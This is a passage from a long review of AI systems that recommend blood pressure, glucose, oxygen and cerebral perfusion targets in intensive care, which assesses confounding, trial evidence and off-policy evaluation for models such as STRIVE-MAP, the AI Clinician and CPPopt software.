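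Epidemiologists have long argued about the same problem with body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. People can reach a given BMI through exercise, diet, surgery or illness, with different consequences for how long they live. Hernán, an epidemiologist at Harvard, does not think the effect of obesity on mortality is a good scientific question. In *Does water kill?* (2016), he makes the same point about drinking water, whose effect depends on whether it comes from a contaminated pump. He recommends describing the treatment in more detail until any remaining vagueness no longer matters.

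*Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2013) gives a formal account of what an estimate means when a treatment has several versions. An analysis then has to adjust for whatever influences which version a patient gets, as well as for whatever influences the level. VanderWeele and Hernán also find that ignoring the versions does no harm in some settings. For example, the distinction wouldn't matter if every way of reaching 80 mmHg carried the same risk. But in intensive care, needing a drug to reach 80 mmHg is itself a sign of serious illness, and the drug has its own risks.

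In this invented example, a database contains 100 patients at a MAP of 80 and 100 at a MAP of 65.

| MAP (mmHg) | Deaths among unaided patients | Deaths among patients on drugs | Deaths among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 of 80 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |
| 65 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A system that compares the totals will recommend 80 mmHg. But the pressure makes no difference for patients who aren't on drugs, and for those who are, the risk of death is 15 percentage points higher at 80 mmHg. The higher pressure has the better total only because most patients at that pressure don't need a drug. The woman with pneumonia is on noradrenaline, so her doctors can follow the recommendation only by giving her more of it. If they did the same for all 80 drug-treated patients at 65 mmHg, and the 50 per cent risk applied to them, 40 would die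 instead of 28.

Developers can correct for this if the records show who was on drugs. If half the patients at each pressure were on drugs, as in the full group of 200, mortality would be 30 per cent at 80 mmHg and 22.5 per cent at 65, and the system would recommend 65. The correction still assumes that drug-treated patients at the two pressures were otherwise alike. If doctors aimed for 80 in the patients they were most worried about, the 15-point difference is also partly due to confounding.

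When the dose is measured also matters. When a doctor orders a higher pressure, the dose rises, so any harm from the extra drug is part of the order's effect. Adjusting for the dose measured after the order would hide that harm. It is better to use the dose just before the decision, which the decision can't have influenced. A marginal structural model can include this earlier dose among the confounders that change over time. Festor and colleagues report adjusting for such confounders but do not list them, so it is unclear whether noradrenaline dose was one.

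Even an estimate that controls for the right confounders may not answer the doctor's question. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) explains that a hazard ratio of 1.21 for BMI and mortality can still have a causal interpretation if the analysis controls for everything that affects both how people reached their BMI and their survival. The ratio then reflects the mixture of ways in which people reached each BMI. Likewise, an estimate for a MAP of 75 to 80 reflects the mixture of unaided, fluid-treated and drug-treated patients in that band. The woman's doctors can use fluid or noradrenaline to try to bring her into the band, but they can't make her reach it unaided.

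The mixture of treatments used to reach a target also varies between hospitals. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) discusses the difficulty of using an effect estimated in one population to make decisions in another when a treatment can be carried out in many ways. If one unit raises blood pressure mainly with fluid and another starts noradrenaline early, the same target can have different effects on similar patients.

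Some researchers think this view of causes is too strict. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that if every causal claim has to specify an intervention, states such as obesity and hypertension no longer count as causes. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* describes a framework in which a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it, whether or not anyone can manipulate it. On either view, it makes sense to say that low blood pressure damages kidneys. A target recommender has the more practical task of predicting what will happen to a particular patient if a doctor orders a higher pressure and a nurse turns up the pump.

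### Glucose and half the mortality

*Optimal blood glucose targets for critically ill patients with sepsis*, a 2025 preprint, relates median glucose over the first 72 hours to death in hospital among 22,374 patients from MIMIC-IV. Mortality was lowest at a glucose of 6.3 mmol/L, or 6.8 in patients with diabetes, and rose on either side. The preprint suggests a target range of 5 to 8 mmol/L (90 to 144 mg/dL) instead of the guideline range of 7.8 to 10.0. Randomised trials support the guideline range, and the largest found more deaths with tight glucose control.

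The size of the claimed benefit is unclear. The results give a reduction in mortality of up to 5 per cent compared with the guideline range, while the summary points give about 50 per cent. Both could be correct if the first figure means percentage points and mortality fell from about 10 to about 5 per cent, but the preprint doesn't include an explanation of the difference.

The analysis adjusted only for age, sex and an organ-failure score. Severe illness raises glucose through stress hormones, so a patient with a median of 6.3 mmol/L was often never very ill. The analysis treats that patient the same as one who had the same median because nurses gave her insulin, which risks pushing glucose too low. A 72-hour median also includes the period in which some patients were already deteriorating, so a high value may be a result of approaching death as well as a cause of death. The preprint calls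 for randomised trials to check its range. Until those trials are done, its result is a poor reason for a system to recommend 6.3 mmol/L as a target.

### What the defence of STRIVE-MAP can settle

STRIVE-MAP's evaluation is much more careful than the glucose preprint's, and its defenders can answer several of these objections. Festor and colleagues adjusted for confounders as they changed over time, checked whether the weighting had worked, and repeated the analysis on patients from another country. The matching study on blood pressure did not adjust for changes in confounders over time because its researchers found suitable matches too difficult to construct.

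The balance check used the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. After weighting, it was below 0.1, the usual threshold for good balance, for every variable checked. This is evidence that the aligned and misaligned periods were similar in those variables. It can't show balance in anything the database doesn't record, such as a doctor's impression that a patient is sicker than her blood results indicate.

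A calculation shows roughly how much such a gap could matter. Suppose that an unrecorded sign of illness doubles the risk of death from 15 to 30 per cent, and that pressure has no effect. If 25 per cent of aligned patients and 40 per cent of misaligned patients have the sign, mortality is 18.75 per cent in the aligned group and 21 per cent in the misaligned group. The odds ratio is 0.87, the same as STRIVE-MAP's. The difference between 25 and 40 per cent would be a large imbalance to remain after good adjustment for lactate and organ failure, so the calculation doesn't show that STRIVE-MAP's result is wrong. Such an imbalance would be much more plausible if the model left out the noradrenaline dose.

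STRIVE-MAP gave almost the same result in Austria and the United States, which makes it less likely that the result comes from one American hospital's habits or record-keeping. A second database can expose such differences. In *Impact of post-transfusion hemoglobin levels on survival in critically Ill patients*, before any adjustment, patients who died had slightly lower average haemoglobin after transfusion than survivors in one American database and slightly higher haemoglobin in another. However, severe sepsis lowers blood pressure and leads doctors to give noradrenaline in both Austria and Boston. If that is the source of the apparent benefit, the bias will appear in both datasets.

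Testing the system on patients left out of its training has a similar limitation. If STRIVE-MAP learned to recommend the pressures that less ill patients tend to have, new patients at those pressures will also tend to be less ill, so they will die less often. The test can show that this pattern holds in new patients, but not that changing a patient's pressure would lower their risk of death.

Developers could learn more by applying the same analysis to a question that trials have already answered. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* studies albumin, a protein given in some intravenous fluids, in patients with sepsis from MIMIC-IV, and checks its analysis against published trials before turning to individual decisions. Festor and colleagues could compare a MAP of 80 to 85 with one of 65 to 70 in older patients with septic shock and see whether their model finds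 a benefit that OPTPRESS did not. If the model did find one, its estimates for individual patients would be hard to trust. Agreement with the trial would support the average result but not the choice of a different band for each patient.

Records of the target that doctors ordered would also help, because doctors can choose what they order. The developers could then compare patients with different ordered targets, whatever pressures they reached. But most patients in MacKay and colleagues' Edinburgh unit had the same target, 65 mmHg. If other units are similar, even a large database will contain few patients whose doctors ordered 80, and those doctors will usually have had a reason for choosing a higher target.

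## Targets computed from randomised trials and bedside measurements

In a randomised trial, patients are assigned to a target at random, so doctors' reasons for choosing a target can't distort the comparison. Developers can train a model on the results to predict which of two targets would suit a new patient better. For brain injury, software can also work out a target from the patient's own blood pressure and the pressure inside the skull, without data on other patients' outcomes.

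### What random assignment adds

Randomisation removes confounding by severity. If 2,000 ventilated patients are randomly assigned to a lower or a higher SpO2 target, the two groups will have roughly equal numbers of sicker patients, and even signs of illness that nobody recorded will be roughly balanced. If more patients then die in one group than chance can explain, the difference in targets is the cause.

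A trial also compares the targets staff aimed for, not the levels patients happened to have. Patients who need little help to keep their SpO2 high are about equally common in both groups, so they can't make the higher target look better than it is.

Trials usually report an average effect, which can hide opposite effects in different patients. If a lower target saved five in every 100 patients in one half of a trial and killed five in every 100 in the other half, the average would be zero. Researchers often look for such differences by dividing patients according to one characteristic at a time, but every patient has many characteristics that may matter. Buell, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults*, used machine learning to consider them together. Their model predicts an individualised treatment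 effect, which is the difference in outcome between two treatments for one patient, given that patient's characteristics. For death within 28 days, it is

τ(x) = P(death | lower target, x) − P(death | higher target, x),

where x stands for the characteristics. A negative value favours the lower target. Nobody can observe τ in a single patient, who gets only one of the two targets, so the model has to estimate it from similar patients in both groups.

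### Training on one trial and testing on another

Buell and colleagues trained their model on PILOT, a trial at one American hospital that compared SpO2 ranges of 88 to 92, 92 to 96 and 96 to 100 per cent. They excluded the middle group, leaving 1,682 patients. According to Critical Care Reviews' *pilot trial*, PILOT randomly assigned the ranges to 18 two-month periods, so everyone treated in the same period had the same target. Randomising 18 periods balances the groups less reliably than randomising 1,682 patients individually. However, Buell and colleagues found almost no clustering of outcomes and did not adjust for it.

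The model's inputs include age, sex, diagnosis, vital signs, creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), ventilator settings, whether the patient was on a vasopressor, and an overall predicted risk of death. Staff recorded all of these before the trial's treatment began, so the target can't have influenced them.

Of six algorithms, the one that did best in repeated tests within PILOT combined many decision trees with a method called the R-learner. In its usual form, the R-learner looks for the function τ(x) that best fits

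Y − m(x) ≈ (A − e) × τ(x).

Y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, and m(x) is the average risk of death for patients with characteristics x, across both targets. A is 1 for the lower target and 0 for the higher one, and e is the share of patients assigned to the lower target, here about a half. Suppose a group of similar patients has an average risk of 30 per cent. If 35 per cent of those with the lower target die, Y − m(x) averages 0.05 and A − e is 0.5, so τ is 0.10. If 25 per cent of those with the higher target die, Y − m(x) averages −0.05 and A − e is −0.5, so τ is again 0.10. This means that the lower target adds 10 percentage points to these patients' risk of death. Subtracting m(x) removes differences in how ill patients were to begin with, so the trees can be fitted to the effect of the target.

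Flexible models can fit chance patterns in one trial's data, so Buell and colleagues tested theirs on another trial, ICU-ROX, which had randomised 965 ventilated patients in 21 Australian and New Zealand units to conservative or usual oxygen therapy. The predicted effect of the lower target on these patients ranged from a 27.2-percentage-point fall in mortality to a 34.4-percentage-point rise. Buell and colleagues then ranked the patients by predicted effect, divided them into thirds and compared deaths under the two targets within each third.

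| Model's prediction | Deaths, lower target | Deaths, higher target | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower target better | 32.7% | 38.9% | −6.1 (−16.5 to 4.3) |
| Little difference | 28.7% | 28.5% | 0.2 (−9.6 to 10.0) |
| Higher target better | 32.9% | 19.9% | 13.0 (3.5 to 22.6) |

The differences follow the predicted order, and a test of whether the effect varied between the thirds gave a p-value of 0.02. Because the comparisons are randomised, confounding by severity is unlikely to explain the differences. Only the last interval excludes zero, so the trial gives fairly good evidence that some patients do better with more oxygen, but much weaker evidence that others do better with less.

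The evidence is weaker still for individual patients. Buell and colleagues report a C-for-benefit of 0.55 (interval 0.50 to 0.60). This statistic is the probability that the model correctly ranks observed benefit, and guessing would score 0.5. A model can therefore sort patients into useful groups even if it ranks individuals little better than chance. The extreme predictions of −27.2 and 34.4 points are for single patients, and no group in ICU-ROX showed effects that large.

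Patients in the third that the model predicted would do better with less oxygen were older and more often had brain injury or heart disease. Those predicted to do better with more oxygen had faster heart rates, higher blood pressure, and more sepsis and lung disease. The woman with pneumonia has features of both groups, because her age and low MAP are more typical of the first and her sepsis and lung infection are more typical of the second. A rule based on sepsis alone would give her the same target as every other patient with sepsis, but the model placed 20 of the 96 patients admitted with sepsis in the third predicted to benefit from less oxygen.

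### How much mortality might fall

Buell and colleagues estimate that mortality in ICU-ROX would have been 6.4 percentage points lower (interval 1.9 to 10.9) if every patient had received the target the model selected instead of a randomly assigned one.

The death counts in the table suggest a smaller gain. If the whole first third had the 32.7 per cent mortality seen with the lower target, the whole last third had the 19.9 per cent seen with the higher target, and the middle third stayed at 28.6 per cent, overall mortality would be about 27.1 per cent. That is about 3 points below the actual 30.2 per cent. The average difference across the three thirds is larger, at about 6.4 points, because it compares the better target with the worse one, and about half the patients already had the better one. The gain could exceed 3 points if the model also sorted patients correctly within the middle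 third, but the published counts don't show whether it did.

The test also can't show whether staff would follow the model's recommendations or what would happen if they did, because nobody treated a patient on its advice. The two trials compared different target ranges. PILOT's were 88 to 92 and 96 to 100 per cent, while in ICU-ROX one group had a target of roughly 91 to 96 and the other was allowed anything from 91 to 100. The model did worse when Buell and colleagues trained it on ICU-ROX and tested it on PILOT instead, which they attribute to ICU-ROX having fewer patients.

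A later trial, LOGICAL, gives some reason for caution about brain injury. It compared conservative with liberal oxygen in unresponsive patients on ventilators after cardiac arrest, a common cause of brain damage from lack of oxygen. ReachMD's *New Findings on Conservative Oxygen After Cardiac Arrest* (2026) describes an alarm at 95 per cent SpO2 in the conservative group and no upper limit in the liberal group. After six months, 38.2 per cent of the conservative group and 39.7 per cent of the liberal group had survived with a favourable functional outcome, according to MRINZ's *Major International Trial Clarifies Oxygen Therapy After Cardiac Arrest*. On average, less oxygen didn't help these patients. This doesn't refute the model, because the model uses many characteristics besides the cause of the brain injury, but it does suggest that the injury alone isn't sufficient grounds for a lower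 target.

Data from larger trials should improve predictions like those of Buell and colleagues, according to *Heterogeneity of treatment effect*, a review of oxygen therapy. UK-ROX recruited 16,500 patients, and the University of Plymouth reports no significant difference between the trial's groups. Mega-ROX has reached 40,000 patients, according to MRINZ, and includes separate studies of sepsis, brain injury and cardiac arrest.

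### Looking for the same differences in blood pressure

STRIVE-MAP is based on the assumption that the best MAP differs between patients with sepsis. The SEPSISPAM trial randomly assigned 776 patients with septic shock to a MAP target of 65 to 70 or 80 to 85 mmHg and found no overall difference in mortality. *Heterogeneity in the response to a high vs low mean arterial pressure* (2025) used the trial's data to test whether the effect of the target varied with patients' baseline characteristics, and found no significant variation (p = 0.664).

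The paper concludes that its results suggest no such variation exists, but 776 patients are too few to establish this. Even if a perfect rule had divided the patients into halves, and 35 per cent of patients died, the effect of the higher target would have had to differ by about 19 percentage points between the halves for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The trial could have missed smaller differences that could matter a great deal to patients. Still, the analysis does not support choosing a MAP target from baseline characteristics.

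The same paper also estimated how the higher target affected mortality through events in the first 24 hours. The effect through the high doses of noradrenaline needed to reach that target was a 2.7-point increase in mortality. The effect through skin that remained mottled, a sign of poor blood flow, was a 1.2-point increase. Both intervals excluded zero. However, patients were randomised only to a target, and severity of illness could have influenced both the dose they needed and the state of their skin a day later, so it could confound these estimates.

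Researchers have found larger differences in other trials. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* describes Shah and colleagues' re-analysis of two trials of early goal-directed therapy, a protocol for the first hours of sepsis treatment that aims for several set values. Among the fifth of patients with the worst predicted response, 31 per cent died under the protocol and 23 per cent under usual care. Among the fifth with the best, the figures were 21 and 31 per cent. Shah and colleagues could not trace the difference to any single component of the protocol, so the re-analysis doesn't show which target should vary. According to the review, the predictions also need testing in new patients.

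### EXPRESS

The oxygen model is now undergoing such a test in the EXPRESS trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The planned enrolment is 3,000 patients on ventilators, randomised to either a personalised SpO2 target or usual care. Tundra Space's *Examination of Personalized SpO2 Targets*, a copy of the trial's registry entry (NCT07536984) updated on 20 May 2026, lists the trial as enrolling by invitation, with a start date of 12 May.

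The model runs inside the hospital's electronic health record. For each patient in the personalised group, it uses baseline characteristics to recommend an oxygen saturation of either 96 to 100 or 88 to 92 per cent. The patient's usual doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists then adjust the oxygen to reach that range. In the usual-care group, clinicians choose their own approach without seeing the model's output. The trial excludes patients whose clinician has decided that a particular approach to oxygen is necessary or unsafe. The main outcome is death in hospital within 28 days, and the trial should finish in January 2030. Syfrah (2026) describes the design in more detail.

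The model can't recommend an oxygen saturation target between 92 and 96 per cent, roughly the range in the sepsis guidelines, because Buell and colleagues left PILOT's middle group out of its training. EXPRESS will therefore often move patients towards the lower or upper end of what their doctors would have chosen. If the personalised group does better, the reason may be the model's choices for individual patients or, if it recommends higher saturation to most of them, a general shift in that direction. A third group with one fixed target for everyone would have separated these explanations.

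The subgroup analyses planned in the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute grant abstract, *Personalized oxygen therapy for critically ill adults*, may help. They include a test of whether patients with a larger predicted benefit gain more from the personalised target. The abstract also describes the model as having "accurately identified" who would benefit, which is hard to reconcile with a C-for-benefit of 0.55.

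With 1,500 patients in each group and 30 per cent mortality under usual care, EXPRESS would almost certainly detect a reduction in mortality if the true reduction is 6.4 percentage points. If it is 3 points, the trial would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting it. A result with no significant difference could therefore mean that the model doesn't help, or that it helps less than its developers expected.

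### A target from the injured brain

After a severe head injury, swelling can raise the pressure inside the skull, the intracranial pressure (ICP). Blood has to enter the brain against that pressure, so staff follow the cerebral perfusion pressure,

CPP = MAP − ICP.

Cerebral perfusion pressure (CPP) is mean arterial pressure minus intracranial pressure, so a patient with a mean arterial pressure of 85 mmHg and an intracranial pressure of 20 mmHg has a CPP of 65 mmHg. American guidelines recommend a CPP of 60 to 70 mmHg for all patients with severe traumatic brain injury. Staff can raise CPP by raising blood pressure, usually with fluid or a vasopressor, or by lowering intracranial pressure if it is high.

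Healthy brain arteries narrow when blood pressure rises, which keeps blood flow steady and slightly reduces the volume of blood in the skull. Intracranial pressure (ICP) then stays level or falls. If injury has damaged this response, called autoregulation, the arteries stretch passively and ICP rises with blood pressure. The pressure reactivity index (PRx) measures the correlation between blood pressure and ICP. Negative values mean that the arteries are responding, and *Recent advances in traumatic brain injury* treats a PRx above 0.25 as a sign of impaired autoregulation.

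In many patients, PRx is lowest at some middle value of CPP and rises on either side. The value at the bottom of this U-shaped curve is the optimal cerebral perfusion pressure, or CPPopt. Beqiri, Smielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of individualised severe traumatic brain injury management using an automated assessment*, explain how their software finds it. A probe in the brain measures ICP and a tube in an artery measures blood pressure. The software averages each signal over 10 seconds and calculates PRx from the last five minutes of these averages. It then sorts PRx values from the past few hours into CPP bands 5 mmHg wide and fits a curve to the band averages. An invented patient might have the curve

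PRx = −0.10 + 0.001 × (CPP − 80)².

The pressure reactivity index (PRx) is about 0.13 at a cerebral perfusion pressure (CPP) of 65 mmHg and reaches its minimum of −0.10 at 80 mmHg, so the optimal CPP (CPPopt) is 80 mmHg. If intracranial pressure (ICP) stays at 15 mmHg, the staff need a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of 95 mmHg to reach that target.

A single curve could easily be misleading, so the software fits 36, each using between two and eight hours of data. It rejects curves that are too flat, fit badly or aren't U-shaped, and averages the rest, giving more weight to those that fit better. It repeats the calculation every minute and smooths the results over two hours, giving the most weight to recent values. It needs at least four hours of data to produce the first target.

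The software calculates CPPopt by fitting a curve to the patient's own signals using fixed rules, not a learned model. The calculation does not use data on whether earlier patients survived, but the developers chose some of the rules by trying them on earlier patients' recordings, mainly to get stable and plausible values.

### The COGiTATE trial

COGiTATE randomised 60 patients with severe brain injury in four European hospitals, assigning 28 to the guideline range and 32 to CPPopt for up to five days. Software prompted staff to review the target every four hours. It suggested only targets between 50 and 100 mmHg, and no more than 10 mmHg from the current one. Clinicians could choose another target but had to enter it with a reason. When the data were too poor to calculate CPPopt, clinicians used the guideline range, the previous target or their own judgement.

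*Personalizing brain perfusion in traumatic brain injury* reports that clinicians followed the recommendations in 90 per cent of cases. About half the recommended values were within the usual range of 60 to 70 mmHg, 31 per cent were between 70 and 80, and 15 per cent were between 80 and 90. Keeping patients near their targets was harder. *Targeting Autoregulation-Guided Cerebral Perfusion Pressure after Traumatic Brain Injury (COGiTATE)* (2021) reports that patients in the CPPopt group spent a median of 46.5 per cent of monitored time within 5 mmHg of their target. This exceeded the goal of 36 per cent, which the investigators had set because earlier patients were near their CPPopt about 30 per cent of the time without anyone aiming for it.

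The main safety measure, a score for the amount of treatment needed to control ICP, did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did the other safety measures. This is limited reassurance with 32 patients, because a complication that affected 9 per cent of patients would have about a one-in-twenty chance of appearing in none of them. The investigators did not design the trial to show whether patients recovered better.

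Average PRx did not differ significantly between the groups either, though improving it is the purpose of the method. In *Does Targeting CPP at CPPopt Actually Improve Cerebrovascular Reactivity?*, Beqiri, Tas and colleagues (2024) found that PRx within the CPPopt group was lower when patients were near their target (median −0.092) than when they were not (−0.057). This difference partly results from the method, because the software places the target where PRx has recently been lowest, and Beqiri and colleagues describe the result as a "sanity check". They also point out that some patients' curves lie entirely in the impaired range. If a patient's PRx runs from 0.30 to 0.55, the software can still produce a target at the curve's lowest point, but autoregulation is poor even there.

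Comparisons outside randomised trials look far more favourable. *Neurocritical care management supported by multimodal brain monitoring after acute brain injury* compares 127 patients treated according to CPPopt with 262 treated according to guidelines. After six months, 75.3 per cent of the CPPopt group and 52.5 per cent of the guideline group had a good outcome. The patients were not randomised, so the CPPopt group may have had better prospects from the start. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Optimal Cerebral Perfusion Pressure Guided Therapy* describes a second randomised trial, COGiTATE II, which will again have 60 patients, in four Dutch hospitals. Its main outcome is a protein that injured brain cells release into the blood. The trial may show that treatment according to CPPopt reduces brain damage, but it is too small to show whether more patients survive.

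### What each method can know about a new patient

The oxygen model can give a target as soon as a patient is on a ventilator, and its estimate is based on deaths in PILOT, a randomised trial. But it uses only measurements taken at the start, so two patients with the same values get the same recommendation even if they would respond quite differently to oxygen. PILOT also provides no evidence about people unlike its participants or about targets it did not compare.

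CPPopt, by contrast, reflects how the individual patient's brain arteries have behaved over the past few hours, and it changes as they change. If the signals are poor, the software can withhold a target. But CPPopt doesn't show whether following the target will help the patient survive. It uses steady blood flow to the brain as a proxy for recovery and doesn't account for the effects of a higher pressure on the heart and lungs. The method also needs a probe inside the skull, which the woman with pneumonia doesn't have, and no comparable signal shows which MAP would suit all her organs.

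*Heterogeneity of treatment effect* suggests using a model to propose the first target and measurements taken during treatment to help refine it. For the woman with pneumonia, doctors might start from a predicted MAP target and reconsider it if reaching it took a high dose of noradrenaline or her skin stayed mottled. The SEPSISPAM analysis offers some support for watching those two signs, but only a trial that randomised patients at that point to keeping or changing the target could show whether the change helps.

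## What is removed when clinicians set the dose

Clinicians still have to find the dose that reaches a target, whether the target comes from old records, a randomised trial or signals from the patient's own brain. The main safety argument for target recommenders is that the software can't get the dose wrong because clinicians set it. This argument is based on the design of these systems, not on trial results, and its strength depends on what goes wrong in systems that do recommend doses.

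### The AI Clinician

The best-known dose recommender is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They developed it on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 from a second American database. For up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, they described each patient every four hours with 48 variables, then used k-means to group these descriptions into 750 states.

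An action combines the total fluid volume and the highest vasopressor dose given during the four hours. Fluid and vasopressors each have five levels, making 25 possible actions. The lowest level is zero, and the other four are bands divided at 50, 180 and 530 mL for fluid and at 0.08, 0.22 and 0.45 micrograms/kg/min for vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues converted all vasopressors to an equivalent dose of noradrenaline. The system recommends the median dose of the band it selects.

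The AI Clinician's reward is plus 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and minus 100 if not. Each four-hour step reduces the reward's weight by 1 per cent, so a death three days ahead counts at about 83 per cent of its full weight. Policy iteration finds the best-scoring action for every state, as in Weng and colleagues' glucose system. Unlike that system, the AI Clinician has a minimum data requirement, which excludes transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

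On the second database, the AI Clinician's policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians' own treatment, on a scale from minus 100 to plus 100. The policy recommended less fluid than patients had received, and vasopressors 30 per cent of the time instead of 17 per cent. These values were estimated from records, and researchers only later tested the system on live patient data.

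### The dispute over low blood pressure

*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) points out that in most of the 500 candidate models Komorowski and colleagues built for the original paper, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians' treatment. It attributes much of this odd result to weighted importance sampling, which counts patients mainly when their treatment matched the policy. If a policy differs from clinicians' treatment of the sickest patients, those patients' deaths hardly affect its score.

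Komorowski and colleagues assumed in their evaluation that the policy would take its recommended action 99 per cent of the time and some other action the remaining 1 per cent. If that 1 per cent is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a patient counts about 2,400 times less when the clinician's action differs from the recommended one at a single step than when the two match, other things being equal.

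Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reply in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-drug score comes only from patients who received no drugs, and that these were the healthiest patients. This explains the odd result, but it also means that the method can give a high score to a policy that would be disastrous for patients in shock. They argue that the AI Clinician's score can't come from the same bias, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor treatment than clinicians gave. But recommending more vasopressors doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched its advice were as ill as the rest.

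Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both fluid and vasopressors. In one patient, it recommended no treatment during a 15-hour period when MAP was below 65 mmHg for much of the time. They attribute this to the reward, which depended only on survival, so the program never learned how vasopressors and fluid relate to blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues object that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that a single hand-picked case proves nothing. The patient's own doctors had tolerated a MAP of 50 mmHg for more than 10 hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. The case is therefore a reason for caution about this type of system, but it doesn't show what the AI Clinician would have recommended.

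On the reward, Komorowski and colleagues answer that restoring a patient's blood pressure doesn't show which pressure is right. Randomised trials had found no difference in mortality between pressure targets in sepsis, and some treatments that improved short-term measurements had led to worse survival. They add that experienced doctors warn juniors against "making the numbers look good". Automatic systems that adjust fluid or vasopressors may succeed in restoring blood pressure, they say, but doctors still won't know which pressure to aim for, or whether the target should change over time.

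This argument supports target recommenders more than it supports the AI Clinician. A nurse can see within minutes how noradrenaline affects a patient's blood pressure, so software doesn't need to learn it from old records. A target recommender is designed to estimate how blood pressure affects survival, which nobody can see on a monitor.

### When to add a second drug

A pressure target also doesn't specify when to add vasopressin to noradrenaline. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a system called OVISS to recommend every hour whether to start vasopressin, but not at what dose. They trained it on data from 3,608 patients in California who were already on noradrenaline. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in MAP, lactate, organ failure and noradrenaline dose, so it included the short-term signals that Jeter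 and colleagues had found missing from the AI Clinician.

In 10,217 patients from other American hospitals, OVISS would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent, while clinicians started it in 31 per cent. It would also have done so at a lower median noradrenaline dose (0.20 micrograms/kg/min instead of 0.37). Patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had lower adjusted odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). Like the STRIVE-MAP result, this is an association in records and could be due to confounding. The data did not include the source of the infection or how long doctors took to bring it under control. A surgeon about to drain an abscess might have good reason to expect the shock to improve without a second drug, but OVISS would have no information about this.

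Clinicians differ on when to add vasopressin. The median noradrenaline dose at which they added it was 0.6 in one Pennsylvania hospital group and 0.14 in the Californian one. A target recommender gives them no help with this decision, so leaving out interventions adds some safety but also removes advice that might have been useful.

### Time steps

Jeter and colleagues' objection to four-hour steps is easier to test than their other criticisms. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can fall sharply, a nurse can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The average for the period may then look normal, so a program could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and call it a compromise between the available data and the need to model rapid changes.

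*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examines this problem in insulin dosing. Suppose a patient's glucose rises at nine o'clock and a nurse increases the insulin ten minutes later. If both events fall in the same time step, the usual precaution is to pair the insulin with glucose readings from the previous step, so that the program can't use information the nurse didn't yet have. But the rise in glucose then appears to come after the extra insulin. In records from MIMIC-IV, Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading and the response to it shared a step.

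Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. A separately trained program stood in for a competent clinician and produced treatment records with irregular intervals between decisions. They trained three learning algorithms on these records, using both the original timings and regular time steps. With four-hour steps, all three did worse than the stand-in clinician, and up to 60 per cent worse than the versions trained on the original timings. Off-policy evaluation on the regular-step data did not reveal the failure, because it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the systems achieved.

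The virtual patients were much simpler than people with septic shock, and the intervals between decisions were random, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient is getting worse. The loss may therefore be larger or smaller in intensive care. Still, 43 of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed used resampled data, and 45 evaluated their systems only on records.

Target recommenders also learn from resampled data. Weng and colleagues used one-hour steps, and an hourly average can hide a short episode of very low glucose or blood pressure. Averaging could distort the choice of target, but the hourly steps can't delay a change of dose, because the nurse doesn't wait for the next step to make one.

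### A falling need for noradrenaline

Suppose the woman with pneumonia needs 0.30 micrograms/kg/min of noradrenaline at noon to keep her MAP at 67 mmHg. Her infection is responding to antibiotics, and the dose she needs falls steadily to 0.05 by four o'clock. Each 0.01 above that need raises her MAP by 1 mmHg, a weaker response than in the earlier titration example.

When a system recommends a dose every four hours, a recommendation of 0.30 at noon stands until 4 p.m. If the system recommends a pressure target of 65 to 70 mmHg instead, the nurse checks the monitor every 15 minutes and lowers the dose by 0.02 whenever the pressure is above 70.

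| Time | Dose needed | MAP if the dose stays at 0.30 | Nurse's dose after the check | MAP with the nurse's dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 0.30 | 67 | 0.30 | 67 |
| 13:00 | 0.24 | 73 | 0.26 | 69 |
| 14:00 | 0.18 | 80 | 0.20 | 70 |
| 15:00 | 0.11 | 86 | 0.14 | 70 |
| 16:00 | 0.05 | 92 | 0.08 | 70 |

At a constant 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the patient receives 72 micrograms per kilogram over the four hours, although 42 would have been enough. The nurse gives about 48, and her blood pressure never goes above 72 mmHg.

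Any competent team would turn the pump down from 0.30 if the monitor showed a pressure of 92. The nurse who does so is departing from the advice if the system recommends a dose, but following it if the system recommends a target. The pressure she achieves also depends on her being at the bedside. If another patient needs her from just after two until four, the dose stays at 0.20 and the pressure reaches 82.

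These four hours would also make misleading training data for the AI Clinician. It uses the highest dose in each step, so they would count as a dose of 0.30 despite the nurse's reductions.

### Six hazards

Leaving the dose to clinicians affects each hazard differently.

| Hazard | Effect of recommending only a target |
|---|---|
| Wrong dose | Removes the software's dosing errors and passes the choice of dose to clinicians |
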